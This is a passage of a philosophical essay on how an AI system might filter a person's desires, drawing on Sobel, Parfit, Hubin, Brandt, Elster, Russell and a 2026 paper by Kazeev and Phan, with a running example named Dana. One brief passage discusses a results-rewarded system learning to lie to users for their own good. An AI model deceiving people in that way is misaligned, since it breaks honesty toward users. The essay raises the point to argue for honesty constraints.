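For this purpose, they propose a parliament based on an idea of Bostrom's. An AI simulates many versions of Dana, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions take seats in the parliament, where they vote on what to do and trade with one another.

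Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that a parliament answers the first three objections. It keeps the many voices and gives them a way to reach a decision. Each member lives only one life, so no one has wiped memories to restore or could be driven mad by restoring them. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the fourth objection may stand, since members who have known a much better life might still vote against Dana's.

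Another difficulty is that, if Sobel's first premise is true, no member has the experience to compare her own life with all the others, so each may overrate or underrate parts of it. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this might refute a definition, but evidence can still be useful when it contains small errors.

But the designers can't know how large the errors are without some other idea of what is good for Dana. Sobel reports a related point from the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If it did, the watch could never be wrong. Muehlhauser and Williamson can say that the parliament is like a real watch, but then someone needs an independent way to check it. Clear cases, such as the bleach, provide a partial check, but a parliament that gets those right could still be badly wrong about whether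 Dana should have children, which is the kind of question for which a parliament was needed.

### Who sits and who counts

The choice of members may determine the result. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of Dana's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". It's easy to agree to exclude the mad, but less clear whether to exclude a version of Dana who became a fanatic. A designer who excludes the fanatic is already judging which of Dana's possible values are good. The members also need a reason to vote for what is good for Dana, since each might prefer whatever would make Dana most like that member.

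Weights raise a similar problem. One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. By her present values, police work scores 3 and conservation scores 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then score 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Give her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest. Police work then scores

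3α + 10(1 − α)

This is more than 5 whenever α is below 5/7. She should join the police if the weights are equal but not if her present self has three-quarters of the weight, even though the jobs are the same in both cases.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also mention that accurate simulations of Dana might matter morally. If they can suffer, an AI that runs thousands of them through unhappy lives may do far more harm than the parliament prevents, and switching them off might also be wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to use an abstract model that does not create people by accident. But if an abstract model can judge a life that nobody has lived, Sobel's first premise is false, and much of the case for giving each life its own version of Dana in the parliament disappears. If the premise is true, the members probably have to experience their lives, and that experience makes them a moral concern.

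### Why scores need a common scale

Suppose the designers have chosen two versions of Dana, one who stayed in her faith and one who left, and have given them equal weight. They ask each to score the two options and add up the scores:

| | Stay in the faith | Leave the faith |
|---|---|---|
| Version who stayed | 10 | 4 |
| Version who left | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **13** | **11** |
| Version who left, scores doubled | 6 | 14 |
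| **New total** | **16** | **18** |

With the first set of scores, Dana should stay. Doubling the second version's scores reverses the result, even though that version of her would still make the same choices.

The designers can't just insist on the original scores, because of how such numbers arise. Pettigrew describes the standard method. Pick any number for the outcome a person likes least and any higher number for the one she likes most. To score something in between, find the gamble between the best and the worst that she thinks exactly as good. If that gamble has a probability p of the best outcome, then

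score = (1 − p) × worst + p × best

The two end points of a scale can be chosen freely. Pettigrew compares adding scores from different scales to averaging northern temperatures in Celsius with southern ones in Fahrenheit.

One suggestion is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. If staying and leaving are the only outcomes, the two versions of Dana then tie, however strongly either of them feels. Suppose the version who left imagines a horrible third outcome, which would score −93 on her original scale. After rescaling, staying scores 0.96 for her and leaving scores 1. The other version still gives staying 1 and leaving less than 1, so her preference now dominates the total unless she can imagine something similarly horrible. Pettigrew rejects the rule for this kind of reason, since imagining new horrors should not change how much anyone values what they have.

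Harsanyi suggested relying on empathy instead. Someone would put both versions on one scale by comparing being the first version in one situation with being the second in another. But Paul denies that people can do this across a transformative experience. This person would also need to understand both lives from the inside, which would make her much like the single judge the parliament was meant to replace. Pettigrew thinks a different method, which he calls the Matching Intervals Solution, can succeed.

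A parliament could avoid scores by taking a majority vote, but then a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Trading votes helps a little, since a member can concede one question to win another that matters more to her. How much she can get still depends on how many votes her side has, and therefore on who chose the members.

### What this means for exposure

All of this does little harm to the exposure reading when the choice is small. Dana can picture how cooks prepare tripe, lose her taste for it, and otherwise remain the same person. She can learn about the bleach without changing at all. Sobel himself uses pineapple as an example of something that can benefit a person who doesn't yet want it, imagining he would love it if he tried it. An informed version of him who has tasted it can advise him well.

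Dana's faith is different because it affects how she would judge almost everything else. A version who stayed knows what prayer is like for someone who has never seriously doubted. A version who left knows what it is like to live without expecting an answer. If the second returned to the faith, she would return as someone who had once left it, so she would not learn what the first version knows. Each may be well informed and reason without error, and each may be glad of the path she took. Exposure therefore gives no single answer for (f), Dana's want to stay in her faith, unless someone first decides which version to listen to. (The order in which one version meets the arguments may matter too, which is a problem for deliberative theories.)

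Shemmer considers a similar case in which a person's informed self converts to a religion. The information permits the conversion but does not require it. The converted self wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to, even after hearing what his informed self wants. Shemmer concludes that an advisor should recommend only what it could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone he has good reason to trust. The justification has to start from desires that the actual person has or has good reason to acquire, and use information that others could in principle check.

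This is close to belief correction, and it would not change Dana's faith unless a checkable fact gave her a reason, by her own standards, to leave it. But Shemmer also shows a problem with the restriction. He imagines a man who hates gay people, and whose informed self lost that hatred after spending two weeks on an island with a gay man. Most readers would say that the actual man would be better off losing it too. His hatred does not rest on a false belief, though, and he would assume that the island had driven his informed self insane. On Shemmer's restricted version of the theory, the informed self cannot reasonably want him to change.

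## Intrinsic theories, which judge a desire by its content

Someone might argue that a system should ignore the hatred in Shemmer's example because it's a bad thing to want, which is a simpler reason than any ideal advisor could give. Intrinsic theories develop this thought by judging a desire only by what it is a desire for.

### What makes a fault intrinsic

On Hubin's definition, a desire is intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality does not depend on anything outside the desire, including contingent facts about the person who has it. A desire that is irrational only because of the person's beliefs or other desires is not intrinsically irrational.

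Philosophers also use "intrinsic" to mean basic, or not derived from another desire, which implies no criticism of a desire's content. In his essay in the Fehige and Wessels collection, Christoph Lumer derives twelve conditions for choosing the preferences a theory of rational decision should start from. One is to use only intrinsic preferences, by which he means basic ones. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also leaves out derived desires. If he wants to join a library only to meet a librarian, and a friend introduces them, he has no unfulfilled desire left. A system that counts only basic desires avoids counting one want twice, but it doesn't judge those desires, and a sadist's wish to watch someone suffer can be one of them.

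### Parfit's argument

Parfit does judge basic desires. On his critical present-aim theory, an informed and clear-thinking person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil those of her present desires that are not irrational. Some desires, and some sets of desires, are irrational in themselves, and a person may be rationally required to have certain desires. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, and treats irrationality as a matter of degree. A partly irrational desire gives a weaker reason, so a filter built on the theory would give some desires less weight and remove others.

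Parfit argues for this view with Hume's example of someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Suppose this person knows the facts, thinks clearly and owns a Doomsday Machine. If any desire that survives ideal deliberation gives a good reason, it would be rational for him to use the machine. A defender of the deliberation view might answer that nobody who thinks clearly could have such a desire. But if the defender makes this true by definition, he has already decided which desires are irrational. If he means it as a prediction, it is hard to check, and Parfit thinks a complete theory should still explain what is wrong with the desire.

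Parfit argues that we normally desire things because something about them makes them worth desiring. If someone reads a book because it is witty, her reason is the wit, not her desire to read. He concludes that it is irrational to desire what is in no respect worth desiring. He imagines someone who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, knowing that he will hate it and expecting no enjoyment, relief from guilt or other benefit.

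Judging desires by their content rules out fewer of them than one might expect. Parfit considers a report of couples who leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy, and concludes that wanting one's life to end at its best point is unusual but not clearly irrational. He thinks wanting there to be parsley on the moon, Thomas Nagel's example, is an excellent whim. In Parfit's view, physical likes and dislikes cannot be irrational, even if what one person enjoys eating disgusts everyone else.

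Parfit thinks the clearest cases of irrational desire are preferences between pains. He imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on another day, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He still prefers the worse pain just because it falls on a Tuesday, which Parfit says is no reason to prefer it.

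Parfit compares the example with cruder versions of common attitudes to show that it isn't too strange to be useful. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because the three weeks count as only one and a half weeks to him. Another man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help victims a quarter of a mile further out. In both cases, the man's concern drops at a cutoff that has nothing to do with how much anyone suffers.

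### Arbitrary from which point of view

Hubin replies that nothing is arbitrary in itself, only from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but not from the point of view of my own interests. Parfit would have to show that reason requires everyone to take some point of view from which Tuesdays make no difference, and Hubin thinks Parfit hasn't shown this.

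Parfit also complains that the man can give no reason for ignoring Tuesdays. If he could give one, such as a belief that Tuesdays are special, his indifference would derive from that belief and some other desire. Hubin argues that nobody can give this kind of reason for a basic desire, including the ordinary desire to avoid pain on every day.

This shows that Parfit has no argument that would persuade someone who doesn't already share his judgement. Even Adams (1989), who thinks Parfit argues persuasively that ultimate aims can be irrational, finds him less helpful on general criteria for identifying them. But Hubin's demand for a deeper standard may also count against a standard he accepts himself. He agrees that a gambler is irrational if her bets don't serve her own goal, and one could ask what makes that standard compulsory. If it needs no further support, perhaps the rule against choosing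 the worse of two pains for no reason doesn't need any either.

Hubin's other objection is stronger. Parfit wanted to show that a single desire can be irrational, but the Tuesday case involves a pattern of concern. The man's indifference looks absurd because he cares so much about pain on the other six days. If he cared little about pain on any day, the same attitude to next Tuesday would be part of a general recklessness. So by Hubin's strict definition, the indifference isn't irrational by itself. The case is better evidence that desires can be irrational in combination than that a single desire can be, which the person who wants future pain for its own sake illustrates better.

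Hubin suggests that even if some things are not worth wanting, a person who wants them may be mistaken rather than irrational, just as someone can hold a false belief on good evidence. Parfit (2001) later drew a similar distinction, holding that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of a desire depends on the person's beliefs. If someone falsely believes that their hotel is on fire, it may be rational for them to jump into the canal, though they have no reason to. Whether a desire is called mistaken or irrational hardly matters for a filter, which only has to determine whether the desire counts.

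### A coherent Tuesday-indifferent person

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended Tuesday indifference. Richard Chappell describes and criticises her defence in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street points out that if the man minds pain once Tuesday arrives, he arranges the agony on Monday and then tries to escape it after midnight, almost as if a new person had taken over his body. This internal conflict may distort our judgement of the case.

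Street therefore imagines Indy, who doesn't care about Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Through some quirk of evolution, he becomes detached every Tuesday, like a monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Once we picture his life in detail, Indy seems odd but no longer obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy may not be suffering on Tuesdays. If he isn't, he prefers to have his pains when they won't bother him, as most people would. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

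Chappell then offers Indy a choice between two sessions in an experience machine. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering that feels exactly as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. The Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

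Street's defence works for people whose Tuesday pains don't trouble them, but Dana's pains will trouble her. However, Chappell's verdict on someone who chooses Tuesday rests on the same intuition as Parfit's, so it doesn't answer Hubin. The exchange still suggests that before a system discounts a strange preference about pain, it should find out what the pain is like for the person.

### Mud and radios

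Richard Norman proposed in 1971 that a rational desire must be intelligible. His example, which Hubin quotes, is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's case of wanting just a saucer of mud. The desire makes sense if the person likes the smell or wants the feeling of possessing something. Norman thinks that without some such account of what is desirable about the mud, wanting it gives no reason to get it.

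Hubin calls the woman Scarlet and asks what we fail to understand about her desire. We may not know whether she wants to own the mud or to hold it, but she can tell us. We may be unable to sympathise until she explains that the mud comes from her old home and reminds her of it. But whether she has a reason to keep the mud doesn't depend on our sympathy. Norman may instead mean that she has no further reason for the desire. In that sense, the desire to avoid pain is unintelligible too. Biology can explain why nearly everyone has that desire, but the explanation doesn't justify it.

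This reply seems right. What people find intelligible depends on who they are, so filtering desires by intelligibility would penalise anyone with unusual tastes or from an unfamiliar culture. Intelligibility is more useful as a check on the system's own inferences. If a system concludes that Dana wants mud for no reason, it has probably misread her and should ask her before acting.

Warren Quinn's radio man (1993) is harder to dismiss. He is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thinks this disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree, but they note that Quinn offers no argument and supply their own. They hold that a person has a reason only if she could rationally believe, on reflection, that she has it. When the radio man reflects,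 he finds no attraction to turning on radios and nothing to be said for it. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does.

Smithies and Weiss's argument is plausible, but it gives little support to intrinsic theories. They conclude that the radio man has no desire to turn on radios because he lacks a feeling. On their account, someone who felt drawn to turning on radios would have some reason to do it, even though the object of the desire is the same. This matters for systems that learn from behaviour, because the radio man's behaviour is purposeful. He will enter a room if he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. A system that treats every stable disposition to act as a desire would attribute to him a strong preference for radios being on.

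### Consistency as a weaker test

A designer who doesn't want to judge what people desire could instead require that their preferences be consistent with one another. The usual example is transitivity. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should not prefer Z to X. If she did, she might pay a little to trade Z for Y, Y for X, and X for Z, and keep repeating those trades forever.

A system can check for such circles without any view about what is good, but it still has to decide how to repair them. Dropping one of the three preferences leaves the order X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; or Z, X, Y, depending on which is dropped, and transitivity gives no reason to choose one order over another.

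Transitivity doesn't exclude any desire for its content either. If you assign any number to each outcome and rank the outcomes by their numbers, the ranking will be transitive. A person who cares only about how many saucers of mud there are therefore has transitive preferences, and so does one who wants as much suffering as possible. Dana's preferences on a Monday are also transitive, because her ranking is the one she would get by adding up the pain in each possible future, leaving out Tuesdays.

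Her preferences do conflict over time. Suppose her dentist charges £10 to move an appointment. On Monday, she pays to move a mildly painful Wednesday procedure to Tuesday, although it will be agonising then. On Tuesday morning, she pays to move it back, so she has spent £20 to end up with her original appointment. A rule against predictable reversals would apply to this case. It would also apply to someone who sets an early alarm knowing that she will want to stay in bed, and it wouldn't show which of her two preferences should take priority. A person who was indifferent to Tuesday suffering all week would never reverse, so the rule wouldn't apply to her.

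Robert Nozick went further in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), which lists 23 constraints on rational preferences. Some concern preferences about one's own preferences, or about the processes that produced them. Others come closer to judging content. Nozick thinks that a preference for being dead, held for no reason, is irrational, because a person has to be alive to make rational choices. Constraints like these detect much more incoherence than transitivity does. But a sadist who is glad to be a sadist, approves of how he became one and wants to stay alive could probably satisfy them, so excluding his sadism requires a further standard that condemns it.

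### Excluding malice

Harsanyi supplies such a standard in the 1982 chapter that also defines rational wants. He excludes clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum of utilities meant to guide moral decisions. He argues that concern for one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of ill will.

Russell takes up the problem for machines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), with a simple model of two people. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by a number c, which measures how much she cares about him:

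U(Alice) = w(Alice) + c × w(Bob)

If c, the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being, is negative, she gains when he suffers. Suppose a hundred spectators each have a c of −0.2 and hurting Bob lowers his well-being by 10. Each spectator gains 2, so the crowd gains 200 and Bob loses 10. A machine that maximises total well-being would hurt him. If the designers replace every negative c with zero, the crowd's gain drops out of the total. Russell thinks this is one case where designers may reasonably, if cautiously, bias the machine's calculation.

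The limits of the rule are harder to set. Russell shows that envy and pride have the same mathematical effect as sadism, because a person who cares about being better off than Bob gains when Bob does worse. If Alice's kindness towards Bob is 0.2, her envy 0.2 and her pride 0.1, she gives his well-being an overall weight of 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1. Alice is not a cruel person, and many people may be like her. A system could leave out only her envy and pride, which keeps her kindness at 0.2, but it would then have to tell these motives apart in her behaviour.

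The economist Yew-Kwang Ng builds on Harsanyi but argues that social evaluation should disregard altruism as well as malice, where either makes a person's preferences diverge from her own welfare. This has some appeal when a system adds up everyone's utility, since Bob's well-being is already counted once and Alice's concern for him would count it again. But a system helping only Alice would serve her badly if it ignored her wish for her children to do well after her death.

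None of this requires sadism to be irrational. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. Harsanyi and Russell exclude malicious preferences for moral reasons, which is easier to defend than claiming that such preferences are irrational. Their rule covers only desires directed against other people. It would exclude the wish of Shemmer's man that gay people fare badly, but probably not his wish to have no gay friends. It also doesn't exclude a person's desire for his own pain.

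### A floor for AI systems

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a much broader standard. They argue that developers should build AI on a floor that no preference can override, rather than align it with people's aggregated preferences, which often sustain corruption, prejudice and other things that people say they want to escape. The AI's objective is competence (solving the user's actual problem) within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it should adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements, such as growth versus conservation.

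The limits are constraints, so the AI can't break them to get a good result. This matters most for honesty. Inflated confidence might help somebody train for a marathon, so a system rewarded only for results would learn to lie to people for their own good. Under these limits, an AI may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial.

The paper's survey evidence is uneven. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten respondents said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. In the European Union, 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. These answers are beliefs about society, and some respondents may have been complaining. The finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable is better evidence, because it concerns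 their own attitudes. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. This is also an attitude, but it includes a belief about what works, so correcting that belief might remove the preference without any judgement of its content.

The floor may also not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where hitting children at home is legal. An accurate and honest AI would tell a parent there about the harm it does. But if the parent knows this and still wants advice on doing it, lawfulness doesn't forbid the answer, and they let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help. They do accept separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests. Ruling out this advice would depend on those limits, which need a standard of harm that the four parts of the floor don't supply.

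### Whose standard it is

The obvious objection to any such list is that it replaces the user's values with the designers'. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part of their floor has an external benchmark. Whatever the population prefers, statements can be checked against reality and plans against their results. They concede that the choice of these benchmarks belongs to a tradition. Their answer is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but a benchmark shows only whether an AI meets a standard, not whether the standard should override what somebody wants. Designers' tastes can also slip in. Kazeev and Phan would let AI adapt to local date formats and dietary habits but make an exception for imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". This is presumably a joke, but an American cook might still prefer cups and ounces.

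A defender can also reply that every filter relies on some standard. Belief correction depends on someone's view of the facts, and exposure depends on someone's view of which facts to picture and how vividly. Even the actual-preference view rests on the judgement that malice should count. This is true, so designers can't avoid responsibility by refusing to make a list.

But some filters depart further than others from what the person herself could accept. Dana wants water, so she would thank a system that corrected her belief about the glass. Someone whose desire is on the designers' list may know every relevant fact, think carefully and still reject the list. The objection is therefore weak against a short list covering malice and pointless agony, which nearly everyone would accept, but it grows stronger with each entry that informed people dispute. It also matters whether users can see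 the list. Kazeev and Phan recommend publishing the floor with its reasons and letting affected communities challenge it, which makes the designers' influence easier to contest but doesn't remove it.

### The verdict on Dana's wants

Dana reaches for the glass (a) because she is thirsty and has a false belief. Thirst is not irrational under an intrinsic theory, and the theory does not cover beliefs, so it must be combined with belief correction to protect her. Her taste for tripe (b) is clearly acceptable under an intrinsic theory, since Parfit holds that physical likes are not open to rational criticism.

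Dana's indifference to future Tuesdays, (c), is the only one of the six that Parfit's theory clearly rejects. A system that followed his theory would count pain on Tuesdays like pain on any other day and stop booking her dental work for Tuesdays. If Hubin is right, the indifference shouldn't be rejected, though the system could still consider that she will object when Tuesday comes.

How an intrinsic theory judges her wish to stay in her faith, (f), depends on who writes the list. Parfit's examples give no reason to exclude it. Kazeev and Phan would probably say that AI should adapt to the user here, since no benchmark settles the matter. But a militant atheist could list faith as not worth wanting, and a religious authority could list it as something reason requires us to want.

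That leaves (d), her loss of interest in studying, and (e), her three hours of videos. A sensible list would exclude neither desire, since many people don't want to study and many enjoy videos. (If Dana opens the app without feeling any pull towards it, she may be like the radio man, but then the system has found a habit rather than a desire.) Suppose her neighbour never wanted to go to university and has always spent her evenings watching films. An intrinsic theory has to treat the two women's desires alike, even though a university barred Dana and a recommender has been influencing her ever since.

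## Genetic theories, which judge a desire by how it was formed

Dana and her neighbour want the same things, but their wants have different histories. Genetic theories hold that a bad history can reduce a desire's authority. Fehige and Wessels's examples of preferences "with a fishy history" are those that come from a drug, a disease, brainwashing or an unfair biography, and those that would not survive psychotherapy. The last example concerns what would happen to a preference rather than where it came from. Richard Brandt's theory combines the two ideas. He explains how desires go wrong as people acquire them, and proposes a test of whether a person would keep a desire after facing the facts.

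### How Brandt thinks desires form

Brandt takes his psychology from theories of conditioning. Many events are pleasant for evolutionary reasons, since creatures that didn't enjoy and seek them would not have survived. If another kind of event regularly accompanies a pleasant one, people come to want that too. A girl whose grandfather always buys her ice cream at the harbour may grow up wanting to be near boats, and may still want this when she no longer cares about ice cream. Aversions form in the same way from unpleasant events. What a person learns about one thing also spreads to things that resemble it, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. (Brandt treats hunger and thirst separately, because they depend on chemical imbalances in the body.)

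This process doesn't require a belief, so the girl's love of boats can be a basic desire. Brandt can therefore reply to Hume that if a person acquired a basic desire through faulty learning, reflecting on the fault may change the desire, even if she never believed anything false.

In *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998), from the Fehige and Wessels collection, Brandt lists seven defects that reflection may expose. The third, fifth, sixth and seventh examples below adapt cases from Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2013).

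1. The person represents the facts inadequately. Sidgwick's champagne drinker knows that he will feel ill, but the thought is too faint to affect him.
2. A temporary state influences the preference. Someone who shops while hungry wants far more food than she will want after lunch.
3. The person generalises from an abnormal case. A dog once bit him, and he now avoids all dogs.
4. The person overlooks unpleasant facts about the object. A couple long for a baby and never think about the sleepless nights.
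5. The person fails to discriminate between things that went together in the past. An infant learned to associate condensed milk with being cared for, and as an adult she craves the milk and neglects her friends.
6. The preference comes from what teachers suggested. A pupil learns to look down on a trade that she would have enjoyed.
7. The preference rests on a false or unjustified belief. A student wants to be a stockbroker to please his parents, who would much rather he were happy.

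### Cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt had already described his test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't the treatment of that name. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excludes the therapist's prestige, words such as "good" and "bad", rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, all of which real therapists use. Any of these could bring in somebody's values, and Brandt wants only facts and logic to affect the result.

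Suppose Tom's parents scolded him whenever they caught him playing. He is now forty, turns down every invitation to a game or a party, and finds jokes irritating. Piper cites a similar aversion as one that Brandt would consider irrational. Even if Tom doesn't believe that play is wrong, the repeated pairing of play with punishment was enough to put him off it.

To test the aversion, Tom first gathers the relevant facts. The two people who scolded him no longer supervise him, and his colleagues play cards every Friday without being punished. Each time he is invited to play, he pictures all this in detail. Two processes that Piper describes may then weaken the aversion. In inhibition, the old association fades because thoughts of play no longer come with punishment. In discrimination, which matters most to Brandt, Tom notices how a friend's card table differs from his parents' living room.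 If the aversion fades, Brandt counts it as irrational. If Tom does all this properly and still hates the idea of playing, Brandt counts the aversion as rational, however unfortunate its origin.

Brandt also uses the test to assess actions. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would do it given her actual desires and the best available information. It is fully rational if her desires would also survive cognitive psychotherapy. The first standard is close to belief correction, and the second combines the exposure reading of informed desire with a theory of learning.

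### Whether a desire would survive or should

Hubin objects that a desire can fail Brandt's test without having anything wrong with it. A man who would stop wanting tripe if he kept picturing where it came from is just squeamish, and this gives him no reason to order something else. Hubin also imagines someone who would no longer want to spend their life with their partner if they knew every thought the partner had ever had. Nobody will ever know all that, and it's hard to see why the effect of knowing it should count against the relationship.

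Hubin concludes that we should judge a desire by whether it should survive exposure to the facts, not by whether it would. His friend should lose her desire to buy the doomed shares because she wants them only to make money. The man who likes tripe has no such reason to lose his desire, since eating tripe would frustrate none of his other desires. Hubin makes the same point about desires that the procedure would create. If vivid thoughts of tripe would give the man a new desire to avoid it, that isn't a reason to avoid it now, while he still likes it.

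Brandt devotes a chapter of the 1979 book to why anyone should care whether their desires are rational. He argues that people dislike the dissonance of having desires that conflict with what they know, and that irrational desires tend to have bad consequences. Both reasons could apply to Tom, whose aversion may have lost him friends. But Brandt admits that the argument doesn't work for someone who is uninterested in happiness or in avoiding dissonance. Hubin agrees that most people have a reason to want rational desires, but says the reason comes from other things they already want. Neither of Brandt's reasons gives the man much cause to worry about his taste for tripe, since tripe is cheap and the taste doesn't bother him.

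Hubin's objection seems right, but it leaves a designer with little to replace Brandt's test with. The designer can still correct beliefs and point out conflicts between desires, but can no longer use faulty learning as a reason to discount a basic desire.

Anna Kusser called her reply to Brandt "Rational by Shock", and the phrase suits the tripe case, where disgust changes the desire without giving a reason against it. J. David Velleman's objection in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) is that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want. A film of a slaughterhouse might end someone's taste for tripe, while an equally accurate film of a cook preparing it might make them hungry. Both films are vivid, so requiring vividness doesn't determine which one to show. If an AI system ran the test, the result might depend on who chose the film.

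### Desires that facts can't change

Brandt's test also approves desires that most people would want it to reject. Sennett describes a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. These desires pass if the facts have no effect on them. If someone were so severely psychotic that no information affected their desires, all those desires would count as rational. Brandt partly accepts this, saying that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them, and that these "qualify as rational". A defender might say that the alcoholic hasn't really taken in the facts, but Sennett thinks this reply either is speculation or assumes what the defender needs to prove.

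Piper attributes the problem to an ambiguity about what it means for a desire to survive the test. Survival might be evidence that the desire is rational for some other reason, which an informed person can recognise, or it might be what makes the desire rational. Brandt chooses the second option to keep values out of the theory. He also counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. So if medical findings about the liver don't weaken someone's desire to drink himself into oblivion, those findings are irrelevant, and nobody can criticise him for ignoring them.

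Brandt has a reasonable defence against the opposite complaint, that his theory would condemn nearly everything people have learned to like. Someone might love Christmas carols only because of childhood Christmases, or love their mother partly because she fed them, and perhaps either feeling could fade if they dwelt on its origins for long enough. Brandt replies that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper answers that "would actually" still describes a hypothetical situation, so it is no different from "could". This seems too quick, because we can often tell what would happen in a hypothetical situation from what merely could. A vase dropped from a tower could conceivably survive, but we know without dropping it that it would break.

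Predicting what reflection would do to a desire is much harder, though. Piper doubts that people who crave wealth because they grew up poor would stop craving it if they thought about their childhoods. They might congratulate themselves on how far they have come and want the money even more.

Sennett also questions the evidence for the procedure. Many effective therapies combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success doesn't show that information works alone. Brandt removes those aids but keeps repetition, vividness and good timing, which seem no more essential to appreciating a fact than the aids he removes. Drugs, rewards and psychoanalysis can change desires too, and Sennett asks why a desire's response to facts should be better evidence of its rationality than its response to a pill. The question has an answer for beliefs, because a drug changes a belief only by disrupting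 the way beliefs normally form. But Sennett knows of no argument that vivid reflection leaves the normal formation of desires intact.

Norman Daniels suggested using stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires, but the test was supposed to identify those desires in the first place. Sennett considers a more modest change, which is to add a third category. Desires that the facts would weaken are irrational, desires that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, and desires that the facts don't affect are neither. The alcoholic's craving would no longer count as rational. An AI system could treat the third category as a reason for caution, but that category would also include any harmless preference that the facts don't affect.

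### Preferences that adapt to what is possible

Some genetic theories judge a desire by how it actually formed, so they don't need to predict how anyone would respond to the facts. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People do something similar when they stop wanting what they can't have. Wanting something they can't get is unpleasant, and the desire fades without their intending or noticing it. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He denies that such preferences have the authority the actual-preference view gives them, because that view implies that fencing off the grapes does the fox no harm.

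Elster separates adaptation from character planning, in which a person deliberately changes what she wants. He does not object to the new desires of a Stoic who trains herself to be content with little. She may end up wanting no more than the fox does, but she knows what she is doing and why.

The two processes also tend to have different results. Suppose a young man values a career in music at 10 and an office job at 4, and then every conservatoire rejects him. Adaptation typically lowers the value he places on the option he has lost. His value for music might fall to 2, so that he now looks down on musicians, though a fall to 4 would have ended his frustration. Elster thinks that adaptation often overshoots in this way. Character planning more often raises the value he places on what remains. He might look for things to enjoy in office work until he values it at 8, while still thinking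 that music would have been better.

An observer usually can't see which process formed a desire, but Elster gives a condition that would rule out adaptation. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity did not shape the desire. He also observes that adapted preferences tend to reverse when the lost option returns, while preferences that people acquire through experience tend to last. So if an AI system suspects that a person has given up on something only because it was unavailable, the system can help make it available again and see what she does.

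*The Desire Machine* tests Elster's distinction with an extreme case, a machine that performs minor brain surgery on people so that they want whatever happens. They are never frustrated, and they lose all motivation to change anything. If satisfying desires is all that makes a life go well, everyone should enter the machine, which seems wrong.

The paper considers judging the change by the desires a person has beforehand, but those would count against almost any change, including a child no longer wanting to be an astronaut. Judging it by the desires she has afterwards favours the desires that are easiest to satisfy, such as a desire for what is already happening. Requiring new desires to be a coherent extension of the old ones would rule out the machine, but it would also rule out growing up, because an adult's desires do not coherently extend those she had at five.

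Elster's theory could reject the new desires if surgeons forced someone into the machine. But a person who understands what the machine does and chooses to enter is planning her character. If her new desires still seem to have little authority, the reason can't be that they formed without her knowledge. *The Desire Machine* concludes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is more worth desiring. This view is not a genetic theory, because it judges the new desires by their content.

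### Preferences that deserve respect anyway

Many disabled people say they are happy with their lives, and some would refuse a cure. An observer who thinks of disability mainly as a loss of options may dismiss this as sour grapes. Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), replies that adaptation looks like a distortion only if we already believe that being disabled is worse than the alternative, so it can't be used to prove that belief. Disabled people also usually know much more about living with their disabilities than the observer does.

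Everyone's wants adjust to what is possible. Few adults are sad that they can't breathe underwater, for example, and nobody proposes to disregard their contentment. If a preference lost its authority just because it had adapted in this way, hardly any preference would have authority.

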